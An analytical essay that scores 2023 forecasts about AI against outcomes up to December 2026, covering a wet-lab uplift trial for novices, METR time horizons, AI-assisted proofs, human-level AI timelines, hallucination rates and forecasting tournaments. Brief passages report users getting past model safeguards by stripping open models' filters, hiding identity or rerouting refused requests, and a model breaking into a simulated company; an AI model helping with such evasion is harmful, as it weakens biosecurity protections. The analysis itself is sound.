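Outside forecasters had also expected more success. Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions from 77 people before the results were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

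| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate predictions, even though they knew the work best. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner, though 17 virologists is a small sample.

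The same forecasters put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, and those who answered again after seeing the results lowered their median to 0.2%. The first estimate was no higher than the earlier panel's baseline, even though o3 had already met the condition under which that panel had given 1.5%. The panels had different members and answered slightly different questions, but the comparison suggests that forecasters give an actual test score less weight than a hypothetical one.

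### Why test scores and laboratory success differ

According to METR (2026), o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Specialists write such questions in precise technical language and include the relevant facts, but a novice may not know which facts matter, what to ask next or when an answer is wrong. A laboratory task also involves many steps, and one bad choice early on can ruin weeks of work.

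Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching. People with LLMs lost confidence in them as the weeks passed, and heavier use didn't predict success on the one task where enough people succeeded to check. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute reported that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with an LLM's help, and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. It gave no figures, so the two findings are hard to compare. Keener participants may also have both asked more questions and worked harder, which could explain the link between use and success.

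The trial at first seemed to support the sceptics' view about hands-on skill. In November, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) challenged that reading, based on the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. One core task began with design choices that people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the LLM group as getting through this stage, and only 12 of them completed the task. But many had ordered both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had tried an approach that could have worked.

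The success rate for the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56). The figure for an average novice is probably below 41%, because people who chose correctly may have been more able in other ways too. But bad advice caused some of the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made the same mistakes. Bad advice is a less comforting explanation than the sceptics', because models can improve at giving advice much faster than people can improve at laboratory work.

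Jia, Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026). They warn against treating inexperience as a defence at all, because they think the simplest kinds of misuse require only basic skills. They and Rodriguez work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that exists to take such risks seriously, but the notebook evidence doesn't depend on the organisation's outlook.

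A new trial with 2026 models would be the best way to settle the matter. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026 by the AI company Reflection, describes a much smaller exercise. Novices had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus, using either Reflection's Beam model or the Chinese model Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither offered material help. However, the exercise had few participants and no laboratory work, and it compared the two models with each other, not with ordinary sources. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

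Amodei's claim about ability is still open. It looks wrong for July 2025, the early end of his range, because models with their filters off did not fill in all the missing pieces for novices. Nobody has laboratory evidence for July 2026. Amodei also did not limit his claim to novices. The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training may benefit more, because they can ask better questions and spot errors. If models helped mainly those people, they could still greatly widen the range of possible attackers.

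His condition about guardrails also matters less than it did in 2023, since anyone can remove a downloaded model's safeguards. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that downloadable models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. With that lag, models as good as those in the trial would have been available without safeguards by early 2026.

### What a few quiet years imply

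No large biological attack has been publicly linked to an LLM. If the chance of an attack is p each year, and the years are independent, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of an attack | No attack in 2 years | No attack in 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 97% |
| 10% | 81% | 73% |

Three quiet years are therefore likely even if the danger is very serious. Someone who began by thinking annual risks of 1% and 10% equally plausible should, after three quiet years, be only 57% confident in the lower figure (0.97 ÷ (0.97 + 0.73)). At an annual risk of 10%, the chance of an unbroken run of quiet years doesn't fall below 5% until the run reaches 29 years. The experts' estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% are even harder to tell apart, because they imply a 99.1% and a 95.6% chance of three quiet years.

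The relevant period is also shorter than three years, because Amodei didn't expect models to be able to fill in all the missing pieces before mid-2025. That left less than a year and a half to observe the harm by December 2026, and safeguards may have prevented some attempts during that time. A claim that LLMs will lead to a large biological attack is still unresolved, and a single attack wouldn't confirm it unless investigators could show that the attacker had needed the model.

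Blocked attempts could be more informative than years without an attack. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists had used Claude for research that could support either medicine or weapons. Some had disguised their location or identity to get access. One online service took requests that Claude would refuse and sent them to a competitor's more permissive model. In another case, Anthropic's filters kept a researcher on its weakest models, which Anthropic thought had given only limited help.

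Anthropic did not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University quoted in *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), said it was impossible to tell whether the work had any connection to a state weapons programme. Scientists in blocked countries might hide their identity simply because they want the best tools for their careers. To judge their purpose, he would want to see their publications, funding and institutions, and any other evidence that their country has an active weapons programme. An AI company can see little of this in a user's conversation with its model.

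## Capability timelines

Amodei's forecast about biological weapons depended on a guess about what models could do two or three years later, and many other 2023 claims about hacking, jobs and persuasion depended on similar guesses. Forecasts of capability are usually easier to check than forecasts of harm, because a test score or a proof can settle them. The exception is "human-level" AI, because people meant very different things by the phrase.

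### Steinhardt's model of 2030

In June 2023 Jacob Steinhardt described a hypothetical language model of 2030, mostly by extrapolating trends. He expected it to be superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics, and he gave numerical estimates for several narrower claims. He also cited two Metaculus forecasts about mathematics tests.

| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: 92% on the MATH test | 2025 | Held up |
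| Metaculus: gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (median date) | 2028 | Held up, three years early |
| Better than most professional mathematicians at proving clearly stated theorems | 2030 | Held up early |
| 50% chance of beating the median professor at five random theorems | 2030 | Still open, but a current model would probably win |
| Superhuman coding | 2030 | Held up for programming contests, still open for software engineering |
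| Several human-days of work without steering | 2030 | Held up for tasks with checkable answers, still open for messier work |
| Runs machine-learning experiments alone, while people direct and judge | 2030 | Held up in part. Models do this for well-defined tasks, but not reliably |
| Writes five times as fast as a person thinks | 2030 | Held up early |
| One developer can run 1.8 million years' worth of human work | 2030 | Still open |
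| 40% chance of assembling a model Ferrari | 2030 | Still open |

The speed forecast was the least demanding. Steinhardt estimated that humans think at 380 words a minute and measured GPT-4 at about the same speed in April 2023. The forecast was five times that speed, or about 42 tokens a second, and OpenAI's GPT-4o was already faster in 2024.

Steinhardt reached the figure of 1.8 million years by assuming that a developer would run the finished model on the enormous number of chips used to train it. The computation that trained GPT-3 could have run that model for about 3,400 years at human thinking speed. He expected a 2030 model to use about 33,000 times as much computation in training. The computation needed to run a model grows only with the square root of its training computation, so the work a developer could get from the training chips would rise about 180-fold. He multiplied by another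 four because GPT-3 was larger than it needed to be, which gave about 2.5 million years. He then lowered the figure because developers might run short of text to train on, and gave a range of 400,000 to 10 million years. Outsiders can't easily check the figure, since the leading companies no longer publish how much computation they use.

Steinhardt was more cautious about physical skills, because training data from the physical world is expensive to collect. General-purpose models have since learned to control robots to some extent. On a trial set of basic robotics tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). These tasks are much easier than assembling a model car from small parts.

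### From school competitions to the Riemann hypothesis

The MATH test consists of competition problems for school students. Google's Minerva model got half of them right in 2022, and in September 2024 OpenAI reported about 95% for its o1 model. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's answers, and former medallists marked OpenAI's.

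Metaculus users gave 2028 as their median date for a gold medal, which implied an even chance of one sooner. The earlier result therefore does not by itself make their forecast wrong. But forecasters in a large 2022 tournament had also thought a gold medal by 2025 very unlikely, so the surprise was widespread.

A year later, models were working on problems that, unlike contest problems, had no known answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score as 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level questions. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how liquids and gases flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution.

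The same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It limits how far the number of primes below any given size can stray from a simple estimate. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and by the next day mathematicians had confirmed the proof with several separate checking programs.

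Alpöge contributed much of the direction. In his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alpöge's role doesn't count against Steinhardt's prediction, because Steinhardt expected models to be part of the research process and limited his claim to theorems that someone had already stated clearly. A model that gets 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier is surely better than most professional mathematicians at proving such theorems.

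No contest has yet settled his separate forecast about five random theorems. If the median professor, working outside their speciality, could prove one of the five, a model with a 50% chance of proving each would have an 81% chance of proving more than the professor. A model with an 80% chance at each would have a 99% chance. Organisers of such a contest would need theorems published after the model's training ended, because its training data may include the proofs of older ones.

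Contest results also support Steinhardt's prediction about coding. GPT-4 solved 3 of 45 hard programming puzzles in March 2023. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the main university programming contest, where the best human team solved 11. But the evidence is more mixed for work unlike contests, such as finding out what a customer wants or changing old code without breaking it, which takes up much of programmers' time.

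### How long a task models can finish

Steinhardt's "very rough" guess was that a 2030 model could work for several human-equivalent days before it needed a reset or outside feedback. In 2023, models usually got stuck after a few thousand words of reasoning.

The closest measurement is METR's "time horizon". METR gives skilled people and models the same tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the people take. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task. A simple version of the curve is

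P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model in March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour. At that rate, the best models would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues instead put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, with the horizon now doubling about every 3.6 months.

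Even people who work on these measurements expected less. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast was much too conservative. The November figure is close to her original median, but METR had changed the tasks by then, so the comparison is loose.

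The exact number of hours is uncertain. For Opus 4.6, the plausible range ran from 5 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with more allowance for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. METR may also have recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would distort the doubling time, and the reanalysis couldn't rule this out.

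A horizon of 27 hours is more than three eight-hour working days, and it can reasonably be compared with Steinhardt's "several human-days" because both count human-equivalent time. METR (2026) has warned that the horizon measures how much human labour a model can replace, not how long the model can work by itself. The model usually finishes much faster than a person would. Models can also run for days by the clock. GPT-6 Astra, for example, typically worked for 42.6 hours without help to break into the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company.

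A 50% success rate is a low standard for work that nobody checks. In METR's 2025 data, the tasks a model completed 80% of the time were about a fifth as long as those it completed 50% of the time. If that ratio still holds, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 5 hours. Extending the same curve gives a 99% success rate only on tasks that take a person about 8 minutes.

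### Benchmarks and real work

A computer can check the answers to METR's tasks, which isn't true of most research. Two of the leading companies have begun to measure how well their models do their own staff's work.

In September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. This is very close to Steinhardt's picture of machine-learning research in 2030, in which models would run experiments and write them up while people gave direction and evaluated the results.

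OpenAI published a second post under the same title in November, with weaker results. Agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed three-quarters of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reports that some OpenAI researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, so they evidently found the agents useful despite the failures.

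In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) used these data to argue that the well-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. The figures he gives imply that models reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart were more than 30 times as long.

Naam is right that benchmarks overstate what the models can do. The 2025 METR paper had already found that models did much worse on "messy" tasks with less structure. But an 80% threshold probably exaggerates the gap, because some real tasks are impossible. The data may be missing, or the idea may be wrong. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam discusses this objection and another, that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies.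 Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, so outsiders can't tell.

Judgement seems to be the models' main weakness. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding success, which is easy when a program can check the answer but hard when it takes months to learn whether a research direction was good.

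In the fields where Steinhardt thought work was easy to check, the models of 2026 have already reached the level he forecast for 2030. He correctly named autonomy as the main limit in other fields.

### Dates for human-level AI

Company leaders gave the nearest dates. In an August 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that in two or three years a model could seem like a generally well-educated person to someone who talked to it for about an hour. He treated this as a separate milestone from a model doing most AI research or transforming the economy.

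How accurate this prediction was depends on what counts as being on a level with an educated person. It held up by Amodei's own definition. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, found in 2025 that people in five-minute text conversations took GPT-4.5, playing a character, for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real person. The experiment didn't test hour-long conversations or whether the model seemed educated, but a model that can discuss almost any university subject at length would have little trouble with either.

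Now suppose that a model matches an educated person only if an employer could give it such a person's job. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that rank highest on its index of AI capabilities. By this definition, the same claim had not come true by its August 2026 deadline.

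In the conversation test, a person chooses the next question, notices when an answer has gone wrong and decides when to stop, whereas an employee has to do those things without being asked. Amodei can fairly claim the conversation result because he specified a conversation, but a newspaper reader who heard only that human-level AI was two or three years away would probably have pictured something closer to an employee.

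Musk's forecast is too vague to score as a whole. His November 2023 list included writing a novel as good as Rowling's, discovering new physics and "invent new technology", but he didn't say how many of the three AI had to achieve. If one is enough, the forecast was true before he made it, because researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had used a neural network to find a new antibiotic in 2020, and a drug is a technology. If he meant all three, the forecast looks wrong on physics, since even the Navier–Stokes result is a theorem about equations that physicists wrote down in the nineteenth century. A fair test for the novel would be a blind comparison of whole books by readers who enjoy that kind of story.

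In November 2023 Siqi Chen, a technology entrepreneur, wrote that within three years "you will either be dead or have a god as a servant". The prediction failed, as neither had happened by November 2026.

OpenAI wrote in July 2023 that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, seemed far off but could arrive this decade. Because it said only "could", this was a warning rather than a prediction. OpenAI set up a team to work out within four years how to control such a system, and disbanded the team less than a year later.

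#### Researchers and forecasters

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years sooner than in a similar survey a year before. It asked others when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave that a 50% chance by 2116.

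The researchers' answers implied that machines would be able to do every task by 2047 but every occupation only by 2116, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Perhaps the word "occupation" made people think about trust, responsibility and customers' preferences. Citing 2047 as the field's considered view without also mentioning 2116 would be misleading.

In a debate that November, three forecasters avoided some of this confusion by first defining what they were forecasting as AI that could do 99% of the jobs people were then doing entirely remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median estimate of 4 years, Cotra gave 13, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI gave 40. Kokotajlo thought models mainly needed to learn to work on long tasks, and would do so quickly. Erdil thought the gap between an impressive demonstration and a whole job was much wider than it looked.

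All three estimates are still open, but there is now evidence for both sides. Time horizons have lengthened, as Kokotajlo expected. If they keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027. The results inside OpenAI and at Epoch look more like what Erdil expected.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues, who wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, have recently moved their forecasts earlier. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist by the end of 2028. The term means a system so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up the AI and hire the best people in the world. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026)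 reported that the whole group now expected such a system in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

They changed their minds because METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7 times, which put the world five months ahead of their scenario.

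The forecast relies heavily on one estimate. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and Anthropic had some of the supporting evidence removed from the published version. In a separate evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model Anthropic was preparing to release, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement on checkable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Still, the forecast has a near date and a fairly clear definition, so it can be scored in about a year.

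Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and led the AI company Inflection in 2023, proposed a test in which an AI is given $100,000 and has to research a market, design a product, find a manufacturer and collect the revenue. He thought it quite likely that within five years AI would do most of this on its own, including the phone calls. Unlike an exam, the test requires more than knowledge. The five-year period ends in 2028.

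### The sceptics

People who expected slow progress mostly named dates far in the future, but some also made claims about the present. Brian Chau wrote in 2023 that AI progress was slowing or close to slowing, put the chance of general AI by 2043 below 5%, and advised economists to assume that capabilities would stay relatively close to 2023 levels. At that time, GPT-4 was nowhere near being able to help prove the Riemann hypothesis. Progress did not slow as Chau claimed, and capabilities did not stay close to 2023 levels. The 2043 forecast can't be scored yet, but Chau's main reason for it no longer holds.

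Ted Sanders and Ari Allyn-Feuer argued in more detail that the chance of transformative AI by 2043 was less than 1%. They defined transformative AI as AI that could do nearly all human work at $25 an hour or less, then listed ten things that would all have to happen and multiplied the probabilities.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
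| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| AI-caused delays don't derail it | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Economic depression doesn't derail it | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of all the conditions gives 0.4%. By December 2026, some of the early conditions looked much more likely than the paper had estimated. The OpenAI models that broke into the simulated company cost $10 or $11 an hour, for work that few people could do. Even so, if the first three conditions were certain, the product would rise only to about 10%, because the definition includes physical work and the list includes wars. Someone could therefore believe that AI will do almost all office work by 2030 and still agree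 with most of the argument. Its weakness is that a long list of conditions gives a tiny answer unless the author raises each probability to reflect that the earlier conditions have been met. For example, a world that had met the first three would be investing enormous sums in chips and robots, which would make later conditions more likely.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought LLMs were the wrong approach. He argued in 2023 that errors build up with every token a model writes, much as they did with every step the first agents took. But later models correct many of their own mistakes. He predicted that within five years nobody sensible would be using such models. That prediction looks very likely to fail, since just over a year is left and more people use LLMs than ever. LeCun's broader view, that machines will need a better understanding of the physical world before they match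 people, could still be correct.

Nothing that happened by 2026 could have confirmed Robin Hanson's estimate of centuries, and only an extraordinary event could have refuted it. But progress since 2023 has been much faster than one would expect if he were right.

### Forecasts that hallucinations would go away

Most capability forecasts were about new abilities, but two company leaders predicted that hallucinations would mostly disappear. Suleyman wrote in June 2023 that they would be "largely eliminated by 2025". The same month, Altman told an audience in India that the problem would be much improved in a year and a half or two, and that people would no longer be talking about it.

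Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, asks them factual questions on a wide range of subjects and lets them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model didn't get right, including those it declined. In November 2026 the firm put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Its October figures were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

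A hallucination rate of 59% means that a model gave false answers to 59% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, not to 59% of all questions. If a is the share of questions a model answers correctly and h is its hallucination rate, the model answers (1 − a)h of all questions falsely. The three models below are invented, and each gets 1,000 questions.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | False answers | Declined | False share of answers given |
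|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows a lot, guesses often | 700 | 59% | 177 | 123 | 20% |
| Knows less, guesses less | 400 | 30% | 180 | 420 | 31% |
| Knows less, seldom guesses | 400 | 4% | 24 | 576 | 6% |

The first model has about twice the second's hallucination rate, but it gives slightly fewer false answers, and a larger share of its answers are correct. This distinction matters for GPT-6.2 Astra, which answered more questions correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2. The third model's answers are the most reliable, but it answers fewer than half the questions. A model that answered none would have a perfect hallucination rate of 0%. The questions are deliberately hard, so these rates don't measure how often a chatbot is wrong about ordinary things.

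Suleyman's forecast that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated" still failed. In September 2025 Claude was giving made-up passwords to spies who had hijacked it, and a year later two of the best models available guessed wrongly on at least half of the questions they couldn't answer. Hallucinations have probably become rarer in everyday use, particularly when a chatbot can search the web, but "largely eliminated" should mean that a user no longer has to check.

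Altman's forecast was partly right. Models make far fewer factual mistakes than ChatGPT did in June 2023, which is roughly what he meant by a "much better place". But people still talk about the problem, and firms publish rankings of models by how often they make such mistakes.

The spread from 4% to 59% suggests that guessing is partly a choice by developers. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that the usual way of scoring models encourages it. Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", while a guess among four options earns a quarter of a mark on average. Developers who train and select models by such scores will tend to get models that guess. They can penalise wrong answers instead, but the model may then decline questions it could have answered, as OpenAI had noticed when it launched ChatGPT.

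## Polls, tournaments and trend lines as forecasting methods

Suleyman and Altman expected hallucinations to fade sooner than they did, but people who forecast AI's capabilities more often underestimated them. Some forecasts were much less accurate than others, partly because the forecasters used different methods. They polled researchers, ran tournaments, took the median of a crowd's guesses or projected a trend.

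### How each method produces a number

In a survey, specialists estimate when something will happen. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how analysts turn the answers to AI Impacts' surveys into a forecast. Each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. An analyst fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and then combines the curves, and both steps require judgement.

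The wording of the question also affects the answers. In 2016, when AI Impacts asked researchers when there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI existing, the median answer was in 40 years. When it asked how likely human-level AI was within 40 years, the median answer was 30%, as Levermore noted.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a paper on that survey, gives reasons to trust researchers anyway. Single breakthroughs are unpredictable, but long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been very regular, and specialists could use similar regularities in AI to make forecasts. But the paper also cites a finding from political science that experts predicted events less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did.

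A tournament adds rewards for accuracy and usually gives people a chance to argue and revise their forecasts. Superforecasters tend to start from a base rate, meaning how often something similar has happened before, and then adjust it for the specific case.

The median of a crowd's forecasts is the one in the middle, so wild guesses have little influence on it. Suppose five people give an event probabilities of 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%. If the event doesn't happen, the median forecast of 10% gets a Brier score of 0.01 (lower is better), while the five people's scores average 0.09. If it does happen, the median scores 0.81 and the average is 0.66. The median therefore does well when the majority is roughly right, but worse than the average person on a surprise like this one, because the few who thought the event more likely have little effect on it.

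Steinhardt argued for trend extrapolation in his June 2023 essay. He thought most people look at the best current system and add whatever improvement feels reasonable, which he called a zeroth-order forecast. In a first-order forecast, the forecaster measures how fast something has been changing and projects that rate forward, allowing for reasons it might slow down or speed up.

Suppose a quantity has doubled every year, from 25 to 50 to 100 today.

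| Forecast | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Add 50 a year, as much as last year's gain | 150 | 200 | 300 |
| Keep doubling | 200 | 400 | 1,600 |

Suppose a quantity starts at 100 and doubles every year. A forecast that it will triple in four years, rising by the same amount each year, would be a quarter too low after one year. After four years, the actual figure would be more than five times the forecast, even though tripling might have felt like a bold prediction. Errors in measuring the doubling time also compound. After four years, the quantity would reach about 2,800 if it doubled every 10 months, but only about 1,100 if it doubled every 14.

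Test scores make this harder to see. Todd admitted he had overlooked that, on a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a model gain two points on a hard test can easily conclude that progress is slow.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best comparison of these methods comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or biological threats. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure, in which participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and specialists. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and the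 merged groups argued before everyone submitted their forecasts again.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the outcomes of four questions about AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
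| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little, and the superforecasters did worse on all four. The Brier penalties for the Olympiad question are

Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955

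Domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835

A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, so both forecasts were very poor. The experts thought a gold medal was 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters did, a bigger difference than the Brier scores suggest. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally, and judged them only on this question, should now put 79% of their trust in the experts (8.6 ÷ (8.6 + 2.3)). The other three questions add less evidence than they seem to, because all four depend heavily on how fast language models improved.

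The spending forecasts suggest one reason for the mistake, since people who expect investment to grow slowly will tend to expect slower progress. Rose Hadshar and the institute compared the tournament's forecasts with Epoch AI's extrapolations. Epoch projected that spending on the largest training runs would grow by 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters expected 6% to 11% and the experts 6% to 20%. Over six years, Epoch's rates would multiply spending by between 6 and 49, and the superforecasters' rates by less than 2.

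#### Results that complicate the lesson

Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could be due to chance. Specialists and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

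The experts lost their advantage partly because of their forecasts about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the experts had expected 600,000 and the superforecasters 320,000. Specialists in both AI and climate technology expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, which put them closer to the outcome on AI but further from it on climate technology. The experts' better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect general optimism about technology rather than knowledge of AI.

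Individual forecasters of either kind also failed to beat two mechanical rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On questions about AI benchmarks alone, predicting no change would have done very badly.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians were more accurate than assuming nothing would change, but no evidence that they were more accurate than extrapolating trends. Taking the median could not correct the AI forecasts because most participants had erred in the same direction.

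People's accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks. The Olympiad result therefore doesn't show whose estimate of the risk of human extinction to believe. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

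### Other forecasts that people have scored

Steinhardt had been running a smaller contest since August 2021, when he paid the forecasting company Hypermind for predictions. Its forecasters predicted that the best MATH score in June 2022 would be 12.7%, but the actual score was 50.3%. He then registered his own forecasts for June 2023, and in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) he compared them with those of other groups. He and the Metaculus crowd did best, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters, and then Hypermind. The results fell at the 41st percentile of his range for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so neither surprised him much.

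Hypermind's forecasters had at one point expected 72.5% on MMLU, although Steinhardt had estimated that combining two existing techniques would already give 74.2%. The actual score was 86.4%. A participant suspected that Hypermind's website had encouraged zeroth-order forecasting, and therefore low forecasts, by displaying the current score. The ranking is rough because it rests on two tests and because the tournament hadn't asked about 2023, so Steinhardt had to judge its participants partly by comparing their 2024 forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus.

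The contest also changed his view of experts. In casual conversations they had underestimated progress even more than the paid forecasters, but they did quite well when they had to write down numbers for a small reward.

#### Surveys of researchers

The forecasts in AI Impacts' 2016 survey of researchers looked accurate overall when Levermore scored them in early 2023. The researchers' answers implied that AI would have met about 9 of 32 milestones by then, and Levermore counted 10. Progress had been faster than the researchers expected in writing and programming, and slower in games and robotics.

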